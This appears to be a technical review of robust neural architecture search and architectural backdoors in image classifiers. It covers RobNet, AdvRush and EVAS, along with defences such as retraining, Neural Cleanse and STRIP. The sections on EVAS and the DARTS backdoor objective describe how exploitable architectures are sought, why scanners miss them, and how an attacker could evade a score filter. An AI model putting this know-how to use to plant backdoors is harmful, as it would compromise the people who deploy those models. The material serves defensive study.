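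Training also matters far more than the choice of architecture. Mok and colleagues report that the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks drops to nearly zero under PGD, though Devaguptapu and colleagues had found somewhat higher accuracy with a shorter attack. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of the networks in the table to between 46% and 53%, a difference of about 7 points between the best and worst architectures. It also lowered clean accuracy, from 97.5% to 85.2% for DARTS and from 97.6% to 87.3% for AdvRush.

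Small differences in the table should not count for much. Both studies also tested RACL, a search method designed to limit how much a network's output changes when its input changes. Its network scored 47.6% under AutoAttack in the earlier study and 48.6% in the later one, and its PGD scores differed by 1.6 points.

### RobNet and AdvRush

Guo and colleagues put attacks into every stage of their search. They built a supernet, one large network that contains every candidate, so the candidates share weights. For each batch of images, they switched off a random selection of operations, attacked the resulting smaller network and trained its weights on the attacked images. To keep the work manageable, they limited the operations to one kind of convolution, a skip connection and "zero".

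They then drew 1,000 smaller networks from the supernet, trained each on attacked images for three more passes over the data, and measured its accuracy on held-out images attacked with PGD. This fine-tuning alone took 3,000 passes, equal to 15 full training runs of 200 passes each.

The 1,000 networks averaged 50.3% under attack, though many scored far lower. Guo and colleagues compared the top 300 with the bottom 300 to see what the robust ones had in common. A simple linear classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly from their lists of operations, and nearly every operation counted in favour of robustness, so densely connected cells were more robust. This is some evidence against the view that skip connections make a network fragile, since half of the operations on the list were skip connections. But denser cells are also usually larger, because they have more convolutions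 and so more weights.

For their best network, RobNet-free, Guo and colleagues let every cell have its own pattern. That made the search space enormous, so they used a quick test to discard weak candidates before fine-tuning. The test measures how much an attack changes the relation between a cell's input and output. In the deeper cells, large changes correlated with a large gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. RobNet-free was 52.6% accurate under a 100-step PGD attack, compared with 47.5% for DenseNet-121 and 46.9% for a WideResNet with more than six times as many weights as RobNet-free.

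AdvRush, the method of Mok and colleagues, does without attacked images during the search. It adds a penalty to the validation loss that DARTS uses to adjust its scores:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;L_{val}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha)+\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_xL(x+hz)-\nabla_xL(x)\rVert$$

Here $\nabla_xL$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and $z$ is the direction in which a one-step attack would change the image. The penalty compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a distance $h$ along that direction. If the two are equal, the loss has a constant slope there and the penalty is zero. A large difference means that the loss curves sharply. The penalty's weight, $\gamma$, is normally 0.01. Computing the penalty requires gradients at only two points instead of a seven-step attack. The search runs for 50 passes as ordinary DARTS and then for 10 passes with the penalty, because the loss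 around an image means little before the weights have learned something.

Mok and colleagues also tried the more obvious method, in which DARTS fits its weights to clean images and its scores to attacked ones. After full adversarial training, the six resulting networks reached between 46.2% and 48.8% accuracy under PGD, less than the 50.5% of plain DARTS. Mok and colleagues suspect that the two halves of the search worked against each other. If so, RobNet may have escaped the problem because it both trained and tested candidates on attacked images.

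The failed networks were also small, with 2.1 to 3.0 million weights, compared with 3.7 to 4.2 million for the five networks that AdvRush found at different settings of $\gamma$. They had few separable convolutions, which made up about half of the operations in the AdvRush cells. Skip connections do not explain the difference, because both groups averaged about 4.8. Depth does not explain it either, because the main AdvRush normal cell is as shallow and nearly as wide as the search space allows, a shape that Pang and colleagues associate with fragility.

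### How much the search adds

In the test by Guo and colleagues, RobNet-free beat DenseNet-121 by 5.1 points under 100-step PGD. When Mok and colleagues trained both networks themselves, the lead shrank to 1.2 points, mainly because DenseNet-121 did better. About three quarters of the original lead therefore depended on how the networks were trained.

Another reason for caution is that PDARTS, which searches only for clean accuracy, scored within 0.1 points of RobNet-free under AutoAttack after adversarial training. Two robust searches tested by Feng and colleagues, DSRNA and WsrNet, scored 44.9% and 43.9%, below plain DARTS. The comparison may be unfair to WsrNet, because this test used only one attack strength and WsrNet's search method aims at robustness over a wide range of them, according to *HERCULES* (2026), a survey of architecture search.

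Wu and colleagues' benchmark allows a more controlled comparison, since all of its architectures had the same adversarial training. Rankings by clean accuracy and by accuracy under PGD had a correlation of 0.985. In 100 runs, a search that tried small changes to one architecture at a time found networks that averaged 47.8% accuracy under PGD when it scored candidates on clean accuracy. Scoring them on PGD accuracy instead raised the average by 0.3 points, to 48.1%. The most robust architecture in the benchmark reaches 48.2%.

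In that experiment, the clean accuracy came from networks that had already had adversarial training, so the search did not reduce the amount of training. But clean accuracy after ordinary training predicted robustness after adversarial training almost as well, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation for PGD accuracy after ordinary training was far lower. Someone who plans to use adversarial training would therefore learn more about a candidate from the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained copy than from that copy's accuracy under attack.

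One possible explanation is that adversarial training is hard, and an architecture that learns easily copes with it better. Ease of learning would then hurt a network under ordinary training but help it under adversarial training. This would fit the good results of AdvRush, whose cell is shallow and wide, and the poor results of DrNAS, whose cell is deeper and narrower. But it is only a guess, and PDARTS did well despite its fairly deep cell.

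The correlations are also limited because they cover the whole search space, including many architectures that do badly at everything. Wu and colleagues found that the two rankings agree less near the top, among the architectures a search has to choose between. NAS-Bench-201 is also tiny compared with the DARTS space.

Careful manual design can achieve as much as robust search. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* presents RobustResNet-A1, a residual network with adjusted depths, widths and blocks. It scored 1.5 points higher than AdvRush under AutoAttack, although AdvRush had 1.7 times as many weights. RobustResNet-A1 has 19.2 million weights, so the AdvRush network in that comparison must have been a scaled-up version.

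Most of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from training. Adversarial training lowered DARTS's clean accuracy by 12 points, but adversarially trained architectures with higher clean accuracy also tend to be more robust, and AdvRush ranks first in the table on both measures. Putting too much weight on robustness during the search can still reduce clean accuracy. When Mok and colleagues made the penalty ten times stronger, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose by 0.6 points and clean accuracy fell by more than 4.

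### Cheaper searches since 2021

The main advance since AdvRush has been faster search. Feng and colleagues list search times of 1 GPU day for DARTS and 4 for WsrNet, and estimate more than 3.3 for RobNet. Their method takes 0.017 GPU days, or about 24 minutes, because it trains no candidates. It draws 1,000 random architectures from the DARTS space, gives each random weights, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. Only that architecture goes through adversarial training. It reaches 50.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, the same as AdvRush four years earlier.

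In simplified form, the score is

$$R=-e^{\lambda t}\times C$$

where $C$ is the curvature term from AdvRush, $t$ stands for training time and $\lambda$ indicates how fast the network would learn. Feng and colleagues derive $\lambda$ from the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one image changes the network's output on another. A high $\lambda$ lowers the score, so the method penalises fast learners, in line with the argument of Pang and colleagues, as well as architectures with a sharply curved loss.

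The first penalty has little theoretical support. The derivation requires a version of $\lambda$ computed on attacked images, which would take a lot of computation. Feng and colleagues instead use the value for clean images and reverse its sign, because they observed that a high $\lambda$ went with high clean accuracy and low accuracy under attack. This pattern can hardly hold for the adversarially trained networks in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, where clean and robust accuracy are so closely correlated that any measure more than weakly correlated with one must correlate in the same direction with the other. The comparison of finished networks also includes no cell drawn at random from the DARTS space, so it is unclear how much the score improves on random selection.

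Other researchers use evolutionary search, which keeps a population of architectures, makes small random changes and retains the best. *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) scores candidates on clean accuracy and on a combined measure of robustness to five attacks, one of which reuses images made to attack another model. A later method reduces the computation needed to search for this trade-off by evaluating candidates at two levels of precision, according to *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey. *NERO-Net* (2026) likewise scores candidates on accuracy before and after an attack, but leaves adversarial training out of the search, on the grounds that it makes the architecture's own contribution hard to isolate. This makes that contribution clearer, but if adversarial training changes the ranking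 as much as it does in NAS-Bench-201, the top-ranked architecture may not be the best one to train against attacks.

### Does a smooth loss help or hurt?

AdvRush rewards the smoothness that Pang and colleagues partly blame for fragility, but the two studies measured different things.

Pang and colleagues plotted the loss of networks with ordinary training around randomly chosen images, in two random directions. The loss looked smoother for networks found by DARTS and ENAS than for ResNet and DenseNet. Mok and colleagues choose among cells from the DARTS space using AdvRush, which measures the loss's curvature in the direction an attacker would take.

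The loss's curvature in a random direction is a poor guide to its curvature in the direction an attacker would choose. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so it can change in 3,072 independent directions. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 300 in one of them and none in the rest. The average curvature in a random direction is then 300/3,072, or about 0.1. A plot along random directions would probably look nearly flat, even if an attacker following the gradient would move in the sharply curved one.

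The two claims also differ on slope. For a small change $\delta$ to an image, the loss is approximately

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient, or slope, and $H$ is the Hessian, a table of curvatures. Take a change of length 1 in the attacker's direction. In a network with a slope of 3 and no curvature, the loss rises by 3. In one with a slope of 1 and a curvature of 2, it rises by 1 + 1 = 2. The smoother network is the more fragile, as Pang and colleagues would expect. But removing the curvature from the second network reduces the rise from 2 to 1, as Mok and colleagues would expect. Smoothness therefore helps when the slope stays the same, and a comparison of networks with different slopes can come out either way.

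Mok and colleagues support their penalty with a theorem by Zhao and others. Under this theorem, the greatest loss an attacker can cause rises and falls with the largest curvature, provided the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. Feng and colleagues cite measurements of this alignment on CIFAR-10, which rose from 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning to 0.90 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The theorem therefore suits adversarially trained networks, on which AdvRush has its best results, much better than the ordinarily trained ones in Pang and colleagues' plots.

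The best independent evidence comes from *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, which compares a measure of slope and the largest curvature with accuracy under attack for every architecture in its dataset, all ordinarily trained. Both measures predicted the ranking well for one-step attacks, and for the other attacks when changes to the image were small. Architectures with low curvature tended to be more robust, which supports Mok and colleagues. But the link broke down for larger changes, especially against APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. This is not surprising, because slope and curvature at a point describe only its immediate surroundings.

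AdvRush's own results are weaker evidence for the benefit of smoothness than they seem. When the penalty strength $\gamma$ was varied over a hundredfold range, accuracy under 20-step PGD stayed between 52.7% and 53.7%. If smoothness were the main source of robustness, a much weaker penalty should have lowered accuracy more. The test included no run without the penalty. The AdvRush network also has about a quarter more weights than the DARTS one, so some of its 2.6-point lead over DARTS may come from size.

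Mok and colleagues also report that adversarial images made for the AdvRush network fool DARTS 35.2% of the time, while those made for DARTS fool AdvRush 33.1% of the time. This gap arises because AdvRush is harder to fool. Images from the two sources were equally effective against ResNet-18, leaving it with 64.4% accuracy. The gap therefore doesn't support Pang and colleagues' argument that a smooth network gives an attacker better gradients.

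The two positions can be reconciled, but on balance the case that smoothness protects a network is stronger than the case that it makes one fragile. Low curvature in the attacker's direction probably gives some protection against small changes, while the random-direction plots cannot show that smoothness made the searched networks weak.

### What a robustness score leaves out

A robustness score depends on the attack used to measure it. After ordinary training, AdvRush scored 55.9% under the one-step FGSM attack. Mok and colleagues highlight this result in their abstract, but they report in their appendix that networks trained this way fall to near zero under PGD. Adversarial training narrows the difference but does not remove it. With adversarial training, the same architecture scored 60.9% under FGSM, 53.1% under PGD and 50.1% under AutoAttack.

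A search that uses a weak attack can also miss more robust architectures. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, scoring candidates on FGSM accuracy instead of clean accuracy raised the selected architecture's accuracy under PGD from 41.2% to 48.3% and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.8 points. These attacks could change each pixel by only 1/255. Accuracy under APGD rose only from 18.7% to 23.2%, although the search space contained an architecture that scored 54.0%. That architecture may have been less accurate on clean images, but a search guided by FGSM was unlikely to find it anyway.

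AdvRush's high accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, needs checking. Mok and colleagues report 91.1% under 20-step PGD and suggest that a robust architecture may be enough on easy datasets. Guo and colleagues used the same perturbation limit with 100 steps and measured 55.6% for RobNet-free. ResNet-18 scored 69.5% in one study and 46.1% in the other, a difference large enough to point to the training or the attack. Mok and colleagues used only FGSM and PGD on SVHN, so their results there have not been checked with AutoAttack.

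Robustness to one kind of change does not imply robustness to another. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* also tested 15 common corruptions, such as blur and random noise. The architectures' rankings under different corruptions were mostly unrelated. A search can include more attacks in its score, but each one requires more computation, and the score still covers only the attacks included.

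These scores don't measure resistance to backdoors. The inner part of the min-max objective considers only images in $S$, where every pixel stays within 8/255 of its original value, but a backdoor trigger can exceed that limit. The trigger in Pang and colleagues' backdoor test was a partly transparent patch of 3×3 pixels, which can change nine pixels by much more than 8/255 and leave the rest unchanged. Adversarial training doesn't include such images, so its objective doesn't reward the network for ignoring the patch.

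Adversarial training, like any other retraining, leaves an architectural backdoor in place. Searching for robust architectures is no safer, because a flawed operation can score well if it behaves normally on clean and slightly altered images. The experiments on RobNet and AdvRush and the two NAS-Bench-201 datasets measured evasion and, in one case, ordinary corruption. None tested for a trigger, so a high score in any of them does not show that an architecture is free of the exploitable cells that EVAS looks for.

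## Retraining and scanning an architecture chosen to be exploitable

EVAS (exploitable and vulnerable architecture search) looks for cells that are easy to attack even though they contain only ordinary operations. The attacker publishes such a cell and waits for other people to use it. A cautious user would train the cell from scratch on clean data and run standard backdoor scanners on the result. *The Dark Side of AutoML* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested these precautions on a cell that EVAS had found. Retraining weakened the attack, but none of the precautions stopped it. The same attack worked on an ordinary ResNet-18 more than half the time, so it is debatable whether EVAS produces a backdoor at all.

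### What EVAS selects for

In most backdoor attacks, one trigger works on every picture. EVAS instead uses a generator, a second neural network that takes a picture and makes a trigger for that picture alone. The trigger consists of a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which sets how much of the pattern to blend in at each pixel:

$$\tilde{x}=(1-m)\,x+m\,p$$

The pattern replaces the pixels of the original picture $x$ where the mask is 1 and leaves them unchanged where it is 0.

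The attacker trains the generator until a model built from the cell assigns the altered pictures to a class the attacker chose. The model trains only on clean pictures, with no triggers. In advance, the attacker can influence only how easily a generator will learn to fool the model, and EVAS selects cells that make this easy.

Measuring this directly would mean training a model and a generator for every candidate. EVAS uses a score that requires no training, based on the neural tangent kernel, which also appears in the robustness score of Feng and colleagues. To define the kernel, let $J$ be the table of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its weights. The kernel is

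$$\Theta=JJ^{\top}$$

and its eigenvalues show how fast gradient descent removes different parts of the error. The score is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, known as the condition number:

$$\kappa=\frac{\lambda_{max}}{\lambda_{min}}$$

A low $\kappa$ means no part of the error shrinks much more slowly than the rest. In the idealised case of an extremely wide network and a step size of $1/\lambda_{max}$, each training step multiplies the slowest-shrinking part by $1-1/\kappa$. After ten steps, about 6% of that part remains if $\kappa$ is 4, and about 66% if $\kappa$ is 25.

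EVAS feeds the generator's pictures into an untrained network with the candidate architecture and takes the derivatives with respect to the generator's weights. A low score therefore predicts that a generator will quickly learn to steer networks with that architecture. The search starts from random cells, makes small changes to them and favours those with the lowest scores.

Pang and colleagues checked the score on 900 random architectures, training a model and then a generator for each. Architectures with low scores were generally easier to attack. The search space was the small one used in NAS-Bench-201, where a cell has six connections and each can be one of five operations. The cell that EVAS returned has five convolutions and one skip connection, so it would not look odd to an engineer.

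### Fine-tuning, pruning and retraining

The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for the EVAS cell, ResNet-18 and two cells drawn at random from the same search space. The last column gives the EVAS cell's clean accuracy.

| Precaution | EVAS cell | ResNet-18 | Random cell 1 | Random cell 2 | Clean accuracy, EVAS cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 47.0% | 94.3% |
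| Fine-tuning | 74.4% | 53.9% | 45.8% | 45.2% | 90.3% |
| Fine-Pruning | 72.6% | 51.0% | not reported | not reported | 90.5% |
| Retraining from scratch | 64.6% | 31.2% | 39.7% | 45.0% | 94.2% |

In the first row, the user runs the attacker's own trained model, and the attacker has trained the generator against exactly those weights.

Fine-tuning continues training that model on clean data, here for 50 passes. It works against an ordinary backdoor if the new training overwrites the malicious behaviour stored in the weights. The EVAS model had learned no malicious behaviour, so fine-tuning had none to overwrite. It lowered the attack's success rate by 7 points and the model's clean accuracy by 4.

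Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean pictures and then fine-tunes the model. It assumes that the neurons responsible for a backdoor usually lie dormant until the trigger appears, as *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) states. Triggers made for individual pictures may each activate different neurons, and Pang and colleagues suggest that the weakness of the EVAS cell is spread over the whole network. Fine-tuning alone reduced the attack's success rate to 74.4%, and adding pruning helped little.

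Fine-Pruning did better on ImageNet16, a set of 16×16-pixel pictures in 120 classes. It cut the attack's success on the EVAS cell from 55.8% to 32.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 45.9% to 40.3%. On this dataset, attack success fell more for EVAS than for ResNet-18 (23 points compared with 15), although the paper describes Fine-Pruning's effect on EVAS as limited and smaller than on ResNet-18. Fine-Pruning is known to reduce clean accuracy. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) attributes this to pruning in the final convolutional layer, which the model also needs for clean pictures.

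Retraining from scratch is the most important test because it matches the case where the attacker publishes only an architecture. With the generator kept fixed and the cell retrained, the attack still succeeded on 64.6% of pictures. This is a better estimate of the danger from a downloaded architecture than the 81.5% in the first row, which applies when the attacker also has the victim's weights.

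Even 64.6% may overstate the attack's success rate for some users, because the attacker's copy and the victim's model were both trained on CIFAR-10. A generator might do worse against a model trained on private images of a different kind. But retraining helps only while the new weights stay secret. An attacker who obtained them could train a new generator, and the success rate would presumably return to about 80%.

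Pang and colleagues argue that the weakness of the EVAS cell resists retraining better than the weaknesses of the other networks because it lies in the architecture. But retraining lowered the attack's success by only 13 and 2 points on the two random cells, compared with 17 points on the EVAS cell and 29 on ResNet-18. Resistance to retraining therefore seems to be common in this search space, and the EVAS cell stands out mainly because the attack succeeded so often on it before retraining. Hand-built backdoors such as the checkerboard path also survive retraining, according to *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2023).

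The user's data also have to be clean. Adding pictures with triggers to the fine-tuning data raised the attack's success rate to about 100% without affecting clean accuracy, even when they made up 0.01% of the data. That is five pictures in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10's training set. The test covered only the EVAS cell, and poisoned training data can plant a backdoor in the weights of almost any network, so the result does not show that the EVAS cell is unusually easy to poison.

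### Scanning the model and its inputs

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, scans a trained model for signs of a backdoor. It uses the fact that a backdoor's trigger is a shortcut into one class. For each class, the scanner searches for the smallest change that moves pictures from all the other classes into it. If one class needs a far smaller change than the rest, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

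To decide what counts as far smaller, the scanner divides each class's distance from the median by the typical distance. Suppose the median class requires changing 100 pixels and classes typically differ from this by about 15. A class that requires changing only 20 pixels then scores 80/15, or about 5.3, which raises an alarm because it is above the threshold of 2.

Neural Cleanse gave the attacker's target class in the EVAS model scores of 0.895 on CIFAR-10, 0.618 on CIFAR-100 and 0.674 on ImageNet16, all well below the threshold. It searches for a single change that works on every picture, and this attack does not use one.

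*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) scans inputs while the model is in use. It lays other pictures over each incoming one and checks how much the model's answers vary. A clean picture of a dog mixed with a ship, a truck and a frog should give uncertain or changing answers. A picture with a universal trigger should give the attacker's class every time, because the trigger dominates each mixture.

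STRIP measures this with the entropy of the model's answer,

$$H=-\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $i$. If the model divides its confidence equally among four classes, the entropy is 2 bits. If it puts 98% on one of ten classes and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy is about 0.2 bits, which would look suspicious.

The test measures AUROC, the probability that the scanner rates a randomly chosen triggered picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5. STRIP scored 0.49 on CIFAR-10, 0.51 on CIFAR-100 and 0.49 on ImageNet16.

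Pang and colleagues conclude that the attack evades both scanners mainly because its triggers are input-specific, though the abstract of the EVAS paper suggests that the architecture is the cause. In an experiment reported in the appendix, they trained generators against all four networks and ran both scanners on each. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse gave ResNet-18 a score of 1.110 and the random cells 1.133 and 1.505, so it missed the attack on those networks as well. STRIP scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on all four.

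*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) introduced input-specific triggers with a backdoor trained into the weights, and they defeated Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Fine-Pruning there too. The three defences also failed against a newer kind of generated trigger in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025). A clean result from any of them is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from input-specific triggers, whatever its architecture.

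Lowering the alarm threshold of Neural Cleanse would not help, because the EVAS cell had the lowest score of the four networks. A threshold low enough to catch it would also flag the other three. Even at a threshold of 2, Neural Cleanse can raise false alarms, as it did for a clean model trained on the face dataset MS-Celeb-1M in *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023).

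STRIP's failure hints at a possible defence. STRIP flags a picture if the model's answers stay unusually consistent when the picture is mixed with others. It missed the triggers, so they must have lost most of their effect in the mixtures. Adding noise to each picture before classifying it might therefore disrupt many of the triggers. Childress and colleagues list this kind of randomisation among the checks to run on a deployed model, but warn that robust backdoors survive it. The EVAS paper does not include such a test, and an attacker who expected the noise could train the generator with noise too.

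### Backdoor or adversarial perturbation?

The strongest reason to doubt that EVAS creates a backdoor is that the attack also works on ResNet-18, which nobody selected for being exploitable. It succeeded on 59.7% of pictures before retraining and 31.2% after. The EVAS cell is more exploitable, but only by degree. On CIFAR-100 the difference is fairly small. The attack succeeded on 61.0% of pictures for the EVAS cell and 53.5% for ResNet-18 before retraining, and on 49.5% and 44.4% after.

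The EVAS attack also works much like an adversarial perturbation. Both start from a model trained on clean data and compute a separate change for each picture. PGD follows the gradient anew each time, while a generator is trained once and then produces each change in a single pass. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* acknowledges that its triggers are hard to distinguish from adversarial noise. But in that attack, the model learned to respond to the triggers during training, and the success rate was close to 100%. The tampering with the model made the original attack a backdoor, and EVAS keeps only the generator.

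Two omissions in the EVAS paper make the comparison harder. The paper states no limit on the size of the trigger, whereas the evasion attacks described earlier could change each pixel by at most 8/255. With a mask of 1 everywhere, the trigger pattern would replace the whole picture, and if it replaced a bird with an aeroplane, "aeroplane" would be the correct answer. The paper also doesn't report how often ordinary adversarial images made on the attacker's copy would fool the retrained model. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of the 64.6% is due to the generator rather than to the general tendency of adversarial images to work on similar models.

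To be a backdoor in the stricter sense, the EVAS cell would need a mechanism that recognises triggers. Pang and colleagues hypothesise that certain combinations of 1×1 and 3×3 convolutions create shortcuts that do this. To explore the idea, they tried all 32 ways of assigning the two kinds of convolution to the cell's five convolutional connections. Attack success ranged from 48% to 87% and averaged 60%, almost the same as for ResNet-18. Only two cells exceeded 70%. The combination of operations clearly affects attack success, but the experiment does not show how.

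Heatmaps of the image regions that influence a model's answer did not reveal a mechanism either. Across 100 clean images, the maps for the EVAS cell overlapped with those for the two random cells by about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the random cells' maps overlapped with each other by 0.64. Inspecting these heatmaps would therefore give little reason to suspect the EVAS cell.

In the EVAS experiments, every operation in the cell processes every picture, and each picture has its own trigger. The experiments therefore do not support Childress and colleagues' description of EVAS as a search for architectures with a dormant "shortcut" subgraph that activates on a specific trigger pattern. A defender who believed this description would inspect the cell for a hidden branch that isn't there.

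EVAS could still be called a backdoor if intention is what defines one, since the attacker chose the cell because it was exploitable. The attacker also has a generator that often works on models they have never seen. But a backdoor usually also gives its maker a private advantage, and anyone who knows the EVAS architecture can train their own generator.

On balance, the EVAS cell is best seen as having an unusually strong form of a weakness that ordinary networks already have. If so, adversarial training is an obvious defence to try, but the paper does not test it. Adversarial training removed most of the difference between DARTS and hand-designed networks under PGD, but it might do less against EVAS because EVAS triggers need not stay within 8/255.

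### Rejecting architectures by their score

The score that guides the attacker is public, so a defender could compute it too and reject the architectures that look most exploitable. Computing the score requires no training, so the check could cover every candidate in a search and, unlike the three defences above, would apply before anyone has spent money on training.

Whether this would work depends on how closely the score tracks the attack's success. Pang and colleagues call the correlation strong for the 900 random architectures, but they give no coefficient. They do publish the scores and success rates of 25 cells made by changing two connections of the EVAS cell. In 205 of the 300 possible pairs of these cells (68%), the cell with the lower score was easier to attack, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The correlation may be stronger over the whole search space, since these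 25 cells are all variants of one design.

Individual scores can be badly misleading. The EVAS cell has the lowest score of the 25, at 3.48. The attack succeeded only 46.8% of the time on the cell with the next lowest score, 3.68. Rejecting cells with scores below 5 would remove four of the 25, with attack success rates of 81.5%, 62.4%, 53.8% and 46.8%, but would keep a cell with a score of 8.18 and a success rate of 60.7%.

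Defenders also cannot save work by reusing the kernel scores that some search tools already compute, because those scores measure how easily the network alone will train. The EVAS paper reports in its appendix a rank correlation of only 0.10 between these scores and attack success. A useful filter has to include a generator, so the defender must guess what kind of generator an attacker would use.

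As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of the EVAS score as a filter. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper, 2023) provides the nearest evidence. It examined whether 15 other scores, nearly all of which can be computed before training, could predict a trained network's accuracy under attack. The study trained a statistical model on the scores of 80% of the 6,466 distinct architectures in NAS-Bench-201 and tested its predictions on the rest. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 as $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

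| Accuracy to predict | Most informative score alone | All 15 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| One-step attack (FGSM) | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| PGD | −0.31 | 0.65 |
| APGD | 0.00 | 0.66 |

A single score predicted clean accuracy fairly well, but its predictions under PGD were worse than guessing the average. Single scores did better on a small version of ImageNet, where one reached 0.58 for PGD, so the result depends on the dataset. Combining all 15 scores improved the predictions a great deal. However, the statistical model had to be trained on the measured robustness of more than 5,000 trained architectures, and few defenders would have the resources to produce that data for a new search space.

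These results are only indirect evidence about EVAS, because the EVAS score was not among the 15 and the attacks could change each pixel by at most 1/255. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that any single score measured before training can separate safe architectures from unsafe ones. Filters that combine several scores, including the one from EVAS, look more promising but would need to be tested separately.

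Childress and colleagues suggest computing simple fingerprints of each candidate's graph during the search to spot sudden structural deviations. They present this as a direction for research and have not tested it. EVAS would be hard to detect this way because its cell has the same kind of structure as thousands of others.

### False alarms and informed attackers

Even a good filter would reject many harmless architectures, because harmless ones are so common. Suppose that 20 of the search space's 15,625 cells are dangerously exploitable, and that the filter catches all 20 but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would then reject about 780 harmless cells, and only 2.5% of the roughly 800 flagged cells would be dangerous. Many of the 15,625 cells are duplicates, since different arrangements of skip connections and missing connections can produce the same network. Among the 6,466 distinct cells,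 the same 5% rate would give about 320 false alarms.

An engineer running a search is unlikely to lose much from these errors, because almost 95% of the cells remain and, according to Pang and colleagues, cells with low scores also tend to be slightly less accurate. The errors matter more to someone judging an architecture from a supplier. About one in 20 architectures designed in good faith would fail the check, so a low score could justify examining the architecture further but isn't enough to accuse the supplier.

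"Harmless" is also an overstatement, since the attack succeeded about half of the time on the two random cells and on 59.7% of pictures for ResNet-18. Rejecting the most exploitable architectures would reduce the extra risk from a malicious choice but leave the ordinary risk in place.

An attacker who knows about the filter can search only among the cells that pass it. Because the score is noisy, some of those cells will be more exploitable than their scores indicate, and an attacker with the resources to train models can find them by testing. In the sample of 25, the best remaining cell would give the attacker a success rate of 60.7%, hardly more than ResNet-18 gives. A search over thousands of cells would probably find a more exploitable one. The filter would therefore make the attack harder to carry out and perhaps less effective, but only an experiment could show by how much.

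For a single downloaded architecture, a direct test is better than the score. The user has to train the model anyway, and can then train a generator against it and compare the success rate with the rate for a ResNet-18 trained on the same data. In the EVAS experiments, training the two parts of the generator took 35 passes over the data in total, which is practical for one model but not for every candidate in a search. This test is harder to evade than the score because it measures exploitability itself. The attacker may have a more powerful generator than the user, but a cell like the one in the paper should still show a clearly higher success rate than ResNet-18.

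The results for the 32 variants of the EVAS cell suggest that changing the size of one convolution could be a precaution that takes even less work, though the paper does not discuss it. The attack succeeded 87% of the time on the most exploitable variant. That variant's clean accuracy of 94.26% exactly matches the figure reported for the EVAS cell, so it is probably the same cell in a second run of the attack. Switching any one of its five convolutions between 1×1 and 3×3 reduced the attack's success rate to between 48% and 60%. In the three cases where a 3×3 convolution replaced a 1×1, clean accuracy stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of the original.

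The attacker in these experiments knew about the change, since each variant had its own newly trained generator. An attacker unaware of it would probably do worse. A user who swaps one convolution before training might therefore remove most of the extra exploitability with almost no loss of accuracy, though larger convolutions make the network somewhat bigger. The evidence is thin because it covers only one cell, one dataset and one run per variant. An attacker who expected such edits could also look for a cell whose neighbours are exploitable, though there is no such cluster among these 32.

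## Controlling the operations and data given to the search

The precautions tested against EVAS start once somebody has an architecture. An engineer who runs the search can act sooner, by limiting what it can build and checking the operations and images it uses. These measures can keep out a hidden detector for a fixed trigger, and they set a minimum accuracy for any architecture the search returns. They do much less against a cell that is easy to attack but contains nothing unusual. EVAS found such a cell in a search space with only five operations.

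### Searching the DARTS space for a backdoor

The researchers who built the checkerboard path by hand also tried to get DARTS to find a backdoor for them. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, they describe a changed objective that rewards architectures for doing badly when a trigger is present. In effect, the search looks for the scores that give

$$\min_{\alpha}\;L_{val}(w',\alpha)-L_{trig}(w',\alpha)\quad\text{where}\quad w'=w-\xi\nabla_wL_{train}(w,\alpha)$$

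Here $L_{trig}$ is the loss on the validation pictures with the trigger added to all of them. The difference is zero if the trigger has no effect and negative if the model does worse with it. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would reward models that do better on triggered pictures, but its description and plot fit the order given here. An earlier attempt maximised $L_{trig}$ alone, and the resulting models did badly with or without the trigger. The attack did not involve the weights, which were trained only on the normal task.

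On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the difference did fall below zero, but only by about 0.03, so the search found architectures that were slightly sensitive to the trigger. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so a gap of this size would lower that probability from 99% to about 96%, which hardly ever changes the answer. In every case, fine-tuning removed the backdoor within a few passes over the data.

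The researchers blame the search space, which they think cannot express the complex connections that a backdoor needs. Their hand-built backdoor, for example, uses an exponential function to pick out very bright and very dark pixels, then multiplies the two results so that it responds only where both occur together. The DARTS list of operations contains no exponential, and DARTS nodes can only add or concatenate their inputs. A convolution could learn to recognise a checkerboard, but an attacker who controls only the architecture does not choose the convolution's weights.

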